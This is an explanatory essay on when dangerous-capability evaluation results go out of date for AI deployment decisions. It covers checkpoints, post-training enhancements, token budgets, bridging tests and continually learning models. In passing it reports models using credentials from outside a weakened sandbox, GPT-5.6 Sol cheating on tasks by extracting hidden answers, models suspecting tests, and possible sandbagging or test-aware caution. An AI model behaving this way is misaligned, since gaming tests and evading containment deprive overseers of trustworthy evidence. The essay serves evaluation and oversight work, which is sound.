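# How recent a dangerous-capability evaluation must be to support a deployment decision

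## What a dangerous-capability evaluation tells a developer deciding on release

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as guiding a person through making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. It measures only what the model is able to do, which may include tasks the model always refuses. Companies that build the most advanced models run these evaluations and use the results when making deployment decisions, which are decisions about whether to release a model, use it internally, update it, widen access to it or keep it available.

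Many large developers have written the practice into a published policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that itself tests models, counts twelve companies with such policies, nine of which set capability thresholds. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a policy or law requires stronger safeguards or a halt. An evaluation result is negative if the model does not show the dangerous capability or stays below the threshold.

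Evaluators obtain a negative result in a particular week, from a particular version of the model, with the tools they have at the time, but the release it supports may last a year or more. Whether the result can support the release for that long depends on how they obtained it.

### From threat scenario to decision

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) summarizes the usual procedure in four steps. Evaluators work out how the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful act, and try to get the model to do those tasks. If the model succeeds, the developer takes some action, such as delaying the release until it has dealt with the risk.

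Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 sets thresholds for two biological threat scenarios. (A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a model.) A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help a person with basic scientific training who wants to make a known weapon but lacks the skill. It reaches CB-2 if a team that wants to design a new weapon but cannot find the rare experts it would need could use the model as a functional replacement for them.

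Evaluators use substitutes to test for either, because they can't have anyone build a weapon. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of current practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three kinds. A developer can compare the new model with an older one that it has already judged safe. It can test for a bottleneck skill, one whose absence holds attackers back, such as laboratory technique. Or it can simulate a large part of the attack, for instance by having novices do a harmless version of the work with and without the model and comparing the results. Some tasks need no human participants. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, cites a test in which an OpenAI model had to simulate modifying the DNA of three benign organisms and then design a way to check its findings.

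The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples) or more computation per task. Developers often test a version trained to refuse less, or not trained to refuse at all, because a refusal would otherwise look like an inability. The Frontier Model Forum advises evaluators to match the effort that the relevant attackers would realistically make, given their resources.

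Deciding whether a score crosses a threshold takes judgment. In November 2026 Anthropic released a successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, after trials in which participants worked with the model on demanding scientific scenarios. According to results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier Anthropic model. Thirteen of the 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Yet no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at identifying which ideas were new. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. The blogger agrees, but objects that Anthropic never made clear what higher number would have changed its conclusion.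 This matters for recency too, because without a known threshold nobody can say how far below it the model was or how soon a small improvement might take it past it.

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model even though it had assessed the model as reaching the Critical level for cyber capability. OpenAI (2026), the model's system card, reported that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level, based on automated benchmarks and expert assessments. Under OpenAI's policy, as the company restated it before the release, a model is at the Critical level if it can find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only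 a general goal.

A developer can still release a model after a positive result, but the decision then depends on safeguards against the capability that was found. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 and, with some uncertainty, that it fell short of CB-2. It then released a version for general use, Claude Fable 5.1, with the biological safeguards already applied to the previous model. That decision relied on safeguards for CB-1 and on a negative result for CB-2.

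A developer can also choose not to rely on a negative result. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports that the company treated a model as having High biological capability, the level below Critical, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Because OpenAI had applied the safeguards anyway, outdated test results would have posed little risk at that threshold.

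### The inference from a negative result

Barnett and Thiergart point out that the procedure relies on the unstated assumption that if evaluators cannot make a model do well on the proxy tasks, it probably lacks the dangerous capability and is safe to deploy.

1. The model failed the proxy tasks under strong elicitation.
2. Therefore the people who will have access to the model cannot obtain the dangerous capability from it.
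3. Therefore the safeguards that the developer has stated are sufficient, and it can release the model with them.

If evaluators fail to elicit a dangerous capability, a developer may infer that users cannot elicit it either. The developer may present this reasoning as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. With or without a safety case, the inference depends on several conditions that may later stop being true.

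If a developer bases a release on a model's failure to show a dangerous capability, the model it tested must be the one it releases. Training produces a series of checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, and testing may begin before the last one exists. Anthropic took the results in its card from the final checkpoints unless it stated otherwise. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers are exploring ways to test a nearby checkpoint and track later changes with automated metrics, but the Forum does not yet consider the technique reliable.

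A model may fail a task with the software available today and pass it with software released next year, even if the model itself hasn't changed. This kind of gain is called a post-training enhancement. It comes from fine-tuning, tools, scaffolding or better prompting, without a repeat of the main training run. (Scaffolding is the program around a model that lets it plan, call tools and try again.) Other models can also serve as tools. The Frontier Model Forum notes that evaluators usually test one model in isolation, while an attacker could pair a model that is good at ideas with one that is good at carrying them out. If so, another company's release can weaken a developer's evidence that its own model lacks a dangerous capability.

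The inference also assumes that attackers are worse at elicitation than the evaluators were. This is plausible for amateurs, especially when the evaluators have a version without safeguards that they can fine-tune, but much less plausible for a state. The assumption also depends on keeping the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, secret. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) observe in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that if the weights leak, attackers are in essentially the same position as the evaluators.

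Finally, the test has to measure the right thing. A model's failure at a proxy task is reassuring only if the dangerous task requires the ability to do the proxy task, and an attacker might find a route that the evaluators did not consider. Someone may discover a flaw in the test only later, but the flaw made the result unreliable from the start.

### Why positive and negative results age differently

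A model that completes a task can do at least that much, which Barnett and Thiergart call a lower bound on its capabilities. The finding normally remains valid for that model, because a saved model does not lose capabilities over time. The developer may retrain it or put filters in front of it, but the original weights can still complete the task.

A success on a dangerous-capability evaluation normally shows that the model has the ability being tested, but the grader may have made a mistake, or the model may have remembered an answer because the test questions were in its training data. A success in a controlled setting also does not show how much of the ability would carry over to a real attack.

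Failing to elicit a dangerous capability does not set an upper bound on what a model can do, because better prompts, new tools or further training might succeed a month later. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that such a failure is not, on its own, strong evidence that the system lacks the capability. This seems slightly too strong for misuse by humans because, as they acknowledge, evaluators then need to consider only what people can get the model to do. If a skilled team with privileged access fails for weeks, that is decent evidence about what an outsider can achieve in those same weeks, but weaker evidence about the following year. Their conclusion is harder to dispute when the concern is a model acting on its own, since it might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit.

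The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers allow for a model's improvement after an evaluation by keeping a safety buffer, treating the result as valid for a limited time, or both. A safety buffer is a gap between the model's measured ability and the threshold, kept so that the model does not cross the threshold before the next test. A time limit is one kind of re-testing trigger, a condition that requires a new evaluation. Another is a capability gain, which some policies have expressed in effective compute. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms, a rough measure of how far a model has advanced.

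### Three dates

Suppose evaluators finish their tests on 3 March, the company approves the release on 25 March, and the model stays on sale until the following January. The result is about three weeks old when the company approves the release and ten months old when sales end. The company may make no further explicit decision during that time, but it still chooses each day, if only by default, to keep the model available.

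The gap between test and decision tends to be short. The Frontier Model Forum says automated comparisons take days and bottleneck tests take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if they turn up something worrying. The gap between the decision and the model's latest day of use has no comparable limit, and a rule that requires only testing before release doesn't address this longer gap.

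A developer's products can also change during the long gap. According to the change log of the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI added an appendix on 29 September 2026, after the model's release, about a new product that runs on it, always-on agents.

A new evaluation result can rely on an older one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, supports the judgement that the model falls short of CB-2 partly by comparing it with Mythos 5.1, whose card had come out three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in the tests and shared several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying. This comparison is sensible and takes little effort, but if somebody found a way around those weaknesses in Mythos 5.1, the finding about Opus 5.5 would also weaken.

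### Kinds of deployment decision

A company's staff often use a model before its public release, possibly for weeks, so an evaluation timed for the public launch comes too late to inform the decision to deploy internally. During that time, a thief could steal the weights, or the model could take unexpected actions inside the company. OpenAI's policy, which METR quotes, therefore requires safeguards for Critical capabilities during development, whatever the company plans to release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a separate review before internal deployment.

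A first release may happen in stages. OpenAI began with a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 models for a small group of trusted partners, at the request of the US government, and continued testing before releasing them more broadly. Each expansion of access is a new decision, even if the model hasn't changed, because the assumptions about attackers change. A negative result that is enough to support release to twenty vetted laboratories may not be enough to support release to any paying customer.

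Updates cause a different problem, in part because versions can share a name. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, it kept the July version in some of its products, so two models with the same name were available at once. A claim that "GPT-5.6 Sol" stayed below a threshold therefore needs to include the month of the version tested.

A company that serves a model from its own computers can add a filter, restrict access or withdraw the model when new evidence arrives. Frontier Model Forum counts this reversibility as a reason to allow some learning after release, though mainly for risks that build up gradually and less for sudden, severe harm. A developer that releases the weights loses these options, because it cannot recall the copies. A finding that the model lacks a dangerous capability then has to hold against every elicitation method that anyone invents for as long as the copies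 exist, and re-testing can warn people of a danger but not remove it.

### Capability, safeguards and propensity

Developers publish capability evaluations alongside tests of safeguards and of propensity (what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do), and the three are easily confused. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports all three for a single model. In the capability test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. On safeguards, the general-use version, Fable 5.2, blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor, while Anthropic maintained that the protection was as robust as before. To test propensity, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment)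 and gave it more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which it could solve only by escaping. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

A fall from 39% to 3.1% is welcome, but it isn't evidence that the newer model is less able to escape. A refusal rate doesn't measure a model's knowledge either, because a model that refused every high-risk biological prompt might still be able to answer them all correctly. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of these prompts, while the best performers refuse over 90%.

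These results go out of date for different reasons. A test of safeguards can lose its value as soon as somebody publishes a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the refusals. The developer can also change the safeguards at any time, so an old test may overstate or understate how well they work. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted the refusal boundaries of two models after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks decline.

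Propensity results depend on the situations the testers chose, and they may be weak evidence from the start if the model can tell it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and according to Help Net Security, Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model could also distort capability results by underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 had found no instance of this.

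Which evidence must be recent therefore depends on what the decision is based on. Anthropic had already accepted that Mythos 5.1 reached CB-1, so repeating that capability test would add little to the case for keeping Fable 5.1 available, but a new jailbreak could overturn that case. For CB-2, the danger is that someone finds a way to make the same model perform better.

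## When the released model is not the model that was tested

Outside evaluators often test a model before its developer has finished training it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, had access to two checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published two weeks later, says that the checkpoints "differ slightly from the deployed model" and that SecureBio plans to rerun its evaluations on the deployed version. Until then, relying on the April results means assuming that the remaining training did not significantly change the model's biological capabilities.

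That may well be true, because late training sometimes changes little more than tone and refusals, but outsiders cannot check. SecureBio gave its knowledge tests only to the later of the two checkpoints, while three experts spent about 22 hours in conversation with both.

If the earlier checkpoint succeeds at a dangerous task, the released model can probably do it too, since later training seldom removes a skill entirely. A failure is weaker evidence about the released model, because later training may have added the missing skill.

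### How long outside evaluators had the model

The blogger miclchen collected the published access periods in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, with quotations from system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did the research and the blogger checked only some of it, but the entries for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (an OpenAI coding model) and GPT-5.5 match what METR and SecureBio themselves reported. In the table, "AISI" means the UK government's AI Security Institute.

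| Model and release | Outside tester | What the tester had | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | An earlier checkpoint, for 7 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing, starting four weeks before release | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | An early snapshot, seven days before release | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | An early checkpoint, then the final one, over two weeks | METR |
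| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days of testing | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Two pre-release checkpoints, for 8 days | SecureBio |

All of these testing periods were shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice describes as appropriate for most such evaluations. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and a second on 26 January, ten days before the release. It declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi says a few days is too little time but suspects that proper testing would have supported the release anyway.

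Evaluators can also lose part of a short testing period. METR received an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. OpenAI confirmed on 11 November that the second was final. The next day, it warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected nearly all its published results after that warning, and it sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

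For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint and a version called "railfree". METR had the right model this time, but it could not firmly measure the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time, because the model often cheated. For instance, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust and relied instead on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the general trend.

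External evaluators have had uneven access to later models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, among its partnerships with AI developers. AISI published an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, but it measured propensity, meaning how often the model carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations.

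### Two results for Claude Mythos Preview

AISI tests cyber capability partly on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

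A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that the earlier checkpoint had never completed.

The published test conditions were the same for each checkpoint: AISI made ten attempts on the same network and allowed up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Neither post says whether the scaffolding stayed the same, so a change in it could explain some of the gap.

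Chance could account for the whole difference. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the nine successes in 20 attempts would split at least as unevenly as 3 and 6, in either direction, with a probability of about 0.37 (two-sided Fisher exact test). Researchers usually want a figure below 0.05 before they call a difference established. The 95% confidence intervals for the success rates are also very wide, at about 7% to 65% for the earlier checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the newer one.

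The Cooling Tower results are inconclusive. If the two checkpoints had the same true success rate, a gap at least as large as the one observed (zero successes against three) would occur with a probability of about 0.21. Pooling the two simulations (3 of 20 against 9 of 20) lowers that probability to about 0.08. For The Last Ones alone, it would have been about 0.04 if AISI had seen the same success rates over 30 attempts per checkpoint.

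Even so, the newer checkpoint probably was stronger. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On that index, the early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, which was two to three months ahead of the trend, and the newer one was about seven months ahead, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The index includes AISI's scores, so it isn't fully independent of them, but it is based on far more than twenty attempts.

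According to Epoch AI, Anthropic gave its partners the newer checkpoint on 7 April. AISI's first published result therefore described a weaker model than the partners were using. Some readers compared GPT-5.5's scores with the early checkpoint's and concluded that Mythos Preview was no better, which was true only of the early checkpoint.

Published results for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones vary too. OpenAI's system card gives 1 success in 10 attempts, the news site The Decoder reported 2 in 10 from AISI's tests, and AISI's post in May gives 3 in 10. The cause might be a different checkpoint, different conditions or luck. Small samples are even more worrying when the result is negative. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence), and an attacker with a model that good would need only a few tries.

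### What survives a change to the model

If a developer trains a model further in one field, old negative results in that field lose most of their value. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by training GPT-5.5 further for work in biology, and its beneficial biological capabilities exceed those of the original. OpenAI published no new results for other fields, on the grounds that the model's capabilities there are "comparable to GPT-5.5". If they are, the old cyber results still apply. But training on long scientific tasks might also make a model more persistent at breaking into a network, so OpenAI could support its claim by rerunning the harder cyber tasks and publishing the results. The lack of new results matters less than it would for a general release, since only vetted organisations get the model.

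Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model is usually weaker, so a negative result for the larger model is some evidence that the smaller one lacks the capability too. A positive result may not carry over, because the smaller model may have lost the skill. A negative result may not carry over either, because the developer may have added training data that the larger model never saw, and because a small model is cheaper to run, so an attacker can afford more attempts. A fair comparison would therefore give both models the same budget as well as the same tasks.

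A developer also cannot assume that a lighter product line will stay below a threshold just because its earlier models did. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant System Card*, GPT-5.5 Instant is the first Instant model that the company treats as High capability in both cyber and biology.

Developers sometimes train a model further and release the update under the same name, so customers may not notice the change. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.5 card that the scores it lists for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from the scores it published at launch. A launch result still holds for the launch version, but a developer needs to compare the two versions before applying it to the update. Companies define a significant change in different ways, and how some laws apply depends on whether somebody has "substantially modified" the model.

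A new feature can change what a customer can do without changing the model's weights. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, but it uses more computation on each answer by working in parallel. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's and tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could change the risk. In one such test, the models designed DNA sequences for particular proteins to bind to. GPT-5.5 succeeded 13.8% of the time and Pro 16.5%. Both scores were so far below the 80% OpenAI had set as the mark of significant ability that the difference between them hardly matters.

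When a developer adds tools after testing, a negative result still holds if the evaluators had already given the model tools at least as good. METR checked this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by trying Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The model did considerably worse with Codex than with METR's scaffold, although METR could not use exactly the same tasks for both.

Fine-tuning access is harder for an evaluation to cover, because each customer can produce a different model. An earlier negative result still applies only if the evaluators also fine-tuned the model, with as much data and skill as a capable customer might have. Results from refusal tests hardly apply, since a modest amount of fine-tuning can remove the refusals.

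### Carrying a result over to another version

The best reason to reuse a result is that the weights are identical. A developer can confirm this by comparing digital fingerprints of the files, but an evaluator who reaches the model over the internet usually has to take the developer's word for it. But identical weights don't guarantee identical performance. AISI and the security company Irregular gave both older and newer models much larger token budgets than evaluators typically use, and their success on cyber tasks rose substantially. A negative result from a small budget may therefore not hold when the same weights are given a larger one.

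If the weights differ, evaluators can run a bridging test, repeating part of the original evaluation on the new version. If the scores are close enough, they rely on the old evidence for the rest. METR did something similar with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had already concluded that GPT-5 and incremental improvements on it were unlikely to automate AI research or to survive on their own outside human control, so it then had to decide whether the new model was an incremental improvement.

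METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for the new model, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Like GPT-5, the new model failed every attempt at two software projects that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. METR asked OpenAI to confirm that it knew of no contradictory evidence and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, but did not independently verify the answers. METR had defined an incremental improvement as one no larger than the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, and acknowledged that defining a change by its results risks circularity. It plans to define changes by inputs such as time or computation instead.

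A bridging test must be able to detect any difference large enough to affect the deployment decision. The two Mythos Preview checkpoints did not differ significantly on The Last Ones, but that would be a poor reason to treat them as equivalent. At success rates like these, ruling out a difference that matters takes dozens of attempts per version. The tasks must also leave room for improvement. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's narrower cyber suite every time, so a much stronger successor would get the same score.

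A developer may instead argue that the new version is no more capable than one it has already assessed, and so should need no stronger safeguards. Anthropic concluded in May 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond its most capable model. This argument can go wrong because models don't improve evenly. In SecureBio's tests, the later GPT-5.5 checkpoint scored 52.0% on troubleshooting virology experiments, the highest score SecureBio had seen on that test. But on rare expert knowledge in biology, the checkpoint scored 53.2%, below the 57.2% that GPT-5.4 achieved after a correction for refusals. Someone who looked only at the second test would have concluded that GPT-5.5 was no more capable than GPT-5.4.

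A skill can also disappear in one version and return in the next. In OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex got past a firewall at least once in 16 attempts, GPT-5.4 never did, and GPT-5.5 did. Some of this may be luck, but GPT-5.4's failure was still a poor predictor of GPT-5.5's result.

The comparison must also account for access. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to roughly 50 companies, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Showing that another model is no more capable than Mythos Preview would therefore not by itself support a general release.

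### Models that learn during deployment

All of these methods require two fixed versions to compare. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that continual learning would take this away. At present a developer trains a model, freezes its weights, tests it and releases it, and the weights stay the same until the next update. A model that learned continually would change its weights as people used it. (A chatbot that looks up notes from earlier conversations doesn't do this, because its weights stay fixed.)

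Oxford AIGI, a research group on AI governance, describes a hypothetical coding assistant that keeps learning after release. The assistant passes its tests and goes on sale. Over six months it picks up exploitation techniques from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. It also learns that users who object to a refusal are usually honest, so it refuses less often. It might learn to recognise a test and behave more cautiously during one. By then the evaluators' report describes a version of the model that is no longer in use, although no attacker has interfered and the developer has announced no update. Continuous testing could also teach the model how to pass the tests.

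One reply is that a learning model still has definite weights at any moment. The developer can copy them, switch off learning in the copy, test it and delete it, so that the model in use learns nothing from the test. It is still unclear how far the model in use can change before the next copy is made. Oxford AIGI suggests limiting how far the model can drift from its tested state before it is automatically re-tested, and logging what it learns. It also suggests separating the parts of the model that hold safety behaviour from the parts that learn, and replacing one-off approval with continuous certification. It concedes that none of these proposals is fully developed.

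The usefulness of a limit on drift would depend heavily on what the developer measured. Scores on dangerous-capability tasks would be a safer measure than distance between weights, because a small change in the weights can produce a large change in behaviour, as fine-tuning that removes refusals shows. Evaluators could also train copies of the model in advance on the sort of material users might supply, to test what it can learn. If a copy stayed well below the capability threshold after this deliberate training, ordinary use would be unlikely to push the model past it. This testing would be expensive, and harder still if each customer's copy learned separately.

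A January 2026 piece from Oxford AIGI acknowledged that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models, and its author thought it was still fairly far off. The argument is therefore mainly a warning about future systems. For models with frozen weights, a developer can still test exactly what it releases if it finishes training early enough to leave time for the tests.

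## When the model stays the same but the result goes out of date

A negative result can stop supporting a release even if the developer tested the exact version it released and has left the weights unchanged for two years. Users may have learned to get more out of the model, the threats around it may have changed, or someone may have discovered that the test was faulty.

### Getting more out of the same weights

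Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used results from other researchers' papers to see how much post-training enhancements improve a model. Ten points on a maths test may be worth more or less than ten points on a knowledge quiz, so Davidson and colleagues made the gains comparable by converting each one into the extra training computation that would have produced it. They called this the compute-equivalent gain.

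Suppose an enhancement raises the test score of a model trained with computation C to p\*. If reaching p\* without the enhancement would take training computation C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the enhanced model does as well on that test as an unenhanced model trained with five times the computation.

One of their examples is a verifier, a second model that picks the best of many candidate answers. Researchers trained a verifier for maths problems on human checks of every reasoning step, whereas earlier verifiers had learned only from whether the final answer was right. This raised the score by about 8 percentage points. Roughly 200 times more training computation had raised it by 20 points. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of computation, the better verifier gave the same gain as increasing training computation by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about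 8.

The table gives one estimate for each kind of enhancement they reviewed.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of original training | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on tests of facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | About 10 times |
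| Scaffolding | A program that lets the model try actions, reflect on failures and search for better ones | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing among answers | A verifier that rates 100 candidate answers | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | About 200 times |
| Better data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on maths tests | About 10% | Unchanged |

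Most of the enhancements had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Many organisations can afford that, though very few can afford a frontier training run, so people with far fewer resources than the developer can make a released model more capable.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and put little confidence in any single figure. Researchers tend to report tests where their technique does well, and a very large gain may only mean that extra training does little to improve scores on that test. One estimate, for a maths model that used cleaned data and a majority vote among its answers, was 1.2 million. They concede that some of these numbers look implausible. Many of the gains are also narrow; a calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic. The models studied are now several generations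 old. Developers have since trained their models to reason step by step, for example, so a current evaluation already includes that gain.

The survey establishes that large, cheap gains were common, but how fast they build up on a fixed model is much less clear. A follow-up, *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, addresses that question but by its own account contains a lot of guesswork.

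Fine-tuning can also improve because other models improve. Researchers trained a small model called Orca on detailed explanations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written, and Davidson and colleagues put the gain at about 10. They add that this technique cannot help the largest models, because it needs a better model as the teacher. But a model that has no better teacher at release may well have several a year later. If its weights are public, anyone can then use those teachers to train it further.

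### More computation per task

The most careful recent measurements concern the amount of computation a model may use on each task, which evaluators usually cap to save money. When AISI and Irregular raised their caps, the gains came partly from tasks that no model had solved before. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate. A run with the 50-million-token budget cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so the cost would have stopped few attackers.

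AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. One recent frontier model had a horizon of about 40 minutes on cyber tasks with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. For models at the current frontier, the same increase raised the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite would take a person 12 hours.

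These gains are so large partly because longer tasks take more tokens. A token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are usually the ones that matter most for a dangerous capability. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones, its simulated 20-hour network attack, until the model had a budget of at least 30 million tokens.

The budget also affects how long a result stays valid. As AISI points out, tokens keep getting cheaper, so capabilities that cost too much to use today may become affordable later. An evaluator might reasonably have decided in 2025 that no criminal would spend thousands of dollars per attempt. The same attempt may cost a tenth as much by the time the model is two years old, which would undermine that assumption even if no one had invented anything new.

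Using more tokens raises scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, including two of AISI's cyber tests, and compared the token budgets typical of published evaluations with much larger ones. With the larger budgets, scores rose by 11.9 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, and by 11.7 on FrontierMath, though they used only 12 FrontierMath problems. On HealthBench, which tests medical reasoning, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added only 0.3 points.

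Scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, also rose only 0.3 points, but evaluators already give models up to about 16 million tokens on it, and the larger budget was less than twice that. When AISI raised the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million, scores on software engineering tasks rose about 25%. A small gain may therefore mean the usual budget was already large.

AISI thinks that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. Experiments by McFadyen and colleagues are consistent with this. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the model was told after each one whether it was right, and 9.3 points when it was not. Someone trying to break into a network usually finds out quickly whether an exploit worked, but someone asking for advice on growing a pathogen can't check it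 during the conversation. Cheaper tokens are therefore probably more likely to make an old cyber result out of date than an old biology result, though none of the seven benchmarks measures help with biological weapons.

The software around the model also matters. LATS, the scaffolding example in the table above, is a program that helped GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on a coding test called HumanEval. GPT-4 had only a basic prompt with a few solved examples, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that it took about ten times as much computation to train. HumanEval is not a dangerous-capability test, and LATS also used far more computation per problem, so the software doesn't explain the whole gain. But if better scaffolding raised scores on a cyber evaluation in the same way, evaluators with plainer scaffolding could report that a model was well below a threshold it was able to cross.

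### Changes around the model

New attack methods may call for new safeguards even if nobody gets anything more out of the model, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies, and most came close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has yet identified. A company that tests only for a fixed list of threats will not notice when the list is out of date.

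A test's scope can be narrow for good reasons. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal et al., 2025) describes an imaginary official who wants to know whether an AI system could help software developers sabotage the critical infrastructure they work on. These insiders already know their target, so the evaluators do not test whether the system can gather information about it from outside. They can also ignore nuclear plants if the country has none. The official cares only about the coming year. If the worry later shifts to outside attackers, the old scores will still be accurate, but they will cover only part of the attack.

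Evaluators can't fix this by testing for everything at the start. Barnett and Thiergart think it may be possible to show that a test covers every threat that human attackers would find, but evaluators would have to be at least as inventive as those attackers. That is hard to claim when the attacker might be a state, and harder still when the threat is an AI system acting on its own, because the system might find routes to harm that no person would.

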